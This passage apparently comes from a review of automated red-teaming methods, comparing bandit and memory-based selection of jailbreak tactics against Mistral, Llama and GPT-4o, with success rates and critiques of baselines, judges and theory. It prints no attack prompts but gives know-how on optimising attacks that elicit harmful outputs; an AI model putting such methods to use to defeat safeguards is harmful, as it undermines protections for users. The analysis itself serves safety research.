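| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
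| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random selection but covered only 22% more requests. Each option the bandit chooses includes a request, so it can raise its success rate by choosing requests the target is more likely to fulfill. This helps a tester find where a model is weak. The results are much weaker evidence that the bandit can find the best prompt for a given goal, because the goal keeps changing.

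The subtle bandit had fewer successes but covered more requests on every target. Using three tactics instead of one also increased coverage. With three tactics, the aggressive bandit covered 53% more requests than random selection on Mistral-7B and 59% more on Llama-3.3-70B. Selection can thus narrow the range of successes, much as training narrows a generator, and counting successes alone does not reveal this narrowing.

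Zymet and colleagues also tested whether a bandit trained on one target works on another. After aggressive training on Mistral-7B, the bandit's network succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further learning, compared with 8.8% for random combinations. They take this as evidence that the models share weaknesses. But the same judge scored both targets, so the network may instead have learned what that judge tends to flag.

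In a second experiment, the trained bandit chose only the tactics for a fixed set of 400 HarmBench goals, with up to 150 attempts at each, and a different classifier judged the responses. It succeeded on every goal against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best competing method succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%, respectively, but those figures come from another paper, and that method writes attacks differently.

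This experiment did not test random selection of tactics, which would have been the most informative comparison. If every goal had the same success probability, a 1.8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4% within 150 attempts. Random combinations had succeeded in 8.8% of trials against the same model, though on other goals and with another judge. Random selection might therefore have done nearly as well.

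Selection took little computation. A run of 10,000 trials took 10 to 12 hours and 70 to 120 GPU-hours, depending on the target. Only one of the seven to ten GPUs trained the bandit, and the rest ran the language models. Runs with random selection took about as long.

### Separating the bandit from the generators

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter generator, each to write in one style of attack. UCB or ε-greedy chooses among the styles, using Llama Guard's score for each response as feedback.

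One experiment tested the training and the selection separately, with a single attempt at each request against Llama 3.1 8B and ε-greedy as the adaptive rule:

| Generators | Styles chosen uniformly | Styles chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The test set was 104 requests, a fifth of the 520 in AdvBench. Adaptive selection therefore added about 13 successes with the untrained generator but only 3 with the trained ones, and a gain of 3 could easily be luck. Training alone added 18. One likely reason selection helped less after training is that training made most styles work reasonably well, so there was less to gain from avoiding the bad ones.

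In the headline results, which allow ten attempts per request, the UCB version succeeded on 99.0% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 46.1% for the best earlier method. But Ziakas and colleagues took the earlier methods' results from another paper, and there is no ten-attempt result for trained generators with uniform selection, so the difference reflects the whole system rather than selection alone. The judge also counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which can be very lenient. A stricter test on HarmBench used a trained classifier and allowed up to 20 attempts. The UCB version succeeded on 85.0% of goals against the same model, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier method, but this test also had no comparison with uniform selection.

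How often a bandit uses a style is a poor substitute for measuring that style's success rate, though Ziakas and colleagues also suggest that the bandit's choices reveal which styles a target is most vulnerable to. The two selection rules often differed in which styles they used most. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy used one style in 45.8% of attempts, while UCB used it in only 7.3%. ε-greedy picks the current leader nine times in ten, so early luck can keep a style in the lead for a long time.

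They attribute their results partly to having enough attempts for the bandit to converge, citing the usual bounds on the number of samples. A rough calculation gives little support for this in the single-attempt test. If the best of ten styles led all the others by 10 percentage points, the difficulty H would be 9/0.1² = 900, but the test had only 104 attempts. The bandit can still avoid very poor styles with so few attempts, which probably explains its gain with the untrained generator.

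### A language model with a memory

In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses from a library of about a dozen attacks and can apply several in succession to the same prompt. Before each choice, it receives the attacks' past success rates and resource use, the combinations that worked on similar goals, and the attacks it has already tried on the current goal. It can therefore react to failures on that goal, unlike the four schedulers.

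Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing from the library on 240 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as both target and judge:

| Selection | Success rate | Model calls per goal | Tokens per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| Random | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

The budgets differ slightly, but the best method used the least, so extra attempts can't explain its advantage. The random baseline is surprisingly weak, though, since three attacks in the library succeeded on 37% to 53% of the goals when used alone. Random selection probably did worse because the attacks build on one another, and a badly chosen one can spoil a prompt that would have worked. The best single attack, which reached 53% with 27 calls, is a fairer comparison. The gain over it is 16 points, compared with 57 over the random baseline.

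Results on Llama-3.1-70B suggest that much of the benefit came from finding one good combination. The full system succeeded on 82% of goals, and the best combination from its memory succeeded on 83% when Zhou and colleagues applied it to every goal. The 83% is probably a little high, because it is the best result among ten combinations on the same benchmark where the system found them. Even so, choosing a different attack for each goal seems to have added little once the system had found this combination.

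The attack library mattered less than the selection. With only human-written attacks, the system reached 75% on Llama-3.1-70B, so the attacks it had added itself raised the result by 7 points. The reported call counts also exclude the 82 model calls used to build the library. A better selection rule does not always make a better system. On GPT-4o, a competing method reached 76% with only six calls per goal, after using about 60,000 calls to develop its strategies.

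### How closely these systems match the theory

Best-arm theory assumes that a tester can evaluate the same candidate several times and then keep the best one. None of these systems fits that description:

| System | Options | Budget in a main test | What a repeated choice means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian red teaming | 63,000 to 1 million inputs | 20,000 tests | Inputs are never repeated |
| Budgeted scheduling | 30 attacks | Up to 500 attempts | The same attack on a new goal |
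| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 672 million pairs | 10,000 trials | A new prompt from the same instruction |
| Red-Bandit | 10 styles | Up to 1,040 attempts | A new prompt in the same style |
| AutoRedTeamer | Combinations of about a dozen attacks | 16 model calls for each of 240 goals | The same attacks on a new prompt |

The systems with few options can try each one many times, so they are never in the data-poor regime. Bayesian red teaming and Adaptive Instruction Composition have far more options than evaluations, but they handle this by predicting success from embeddings. SiRI, bracketing and Box Thirding use no such predictions, so the red-teaming results neither support nor contradict their guarantees. None of the five studies tested sequential halving either.

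Few theoretical guarantees for these methods apply to red teaming. The standard bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling concern the total number of successes and don't cover success within five or ten attempts. They also assume that a tester picks one option at a time and that success rates stay fixed, but a new defence changes those rates. Bounds for the neural version of Thompson sampling assume an extremely wide network, whereas the one in Adaptive Instruction Composition has 100 hidden units. Bayesian red teaming and AutoRedTeamer come with no bounds.

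The systems also have a different aim, which is to collect successes or find at least one per goal. Their main results count each success once, no matter how reliable the prompt that produced it.
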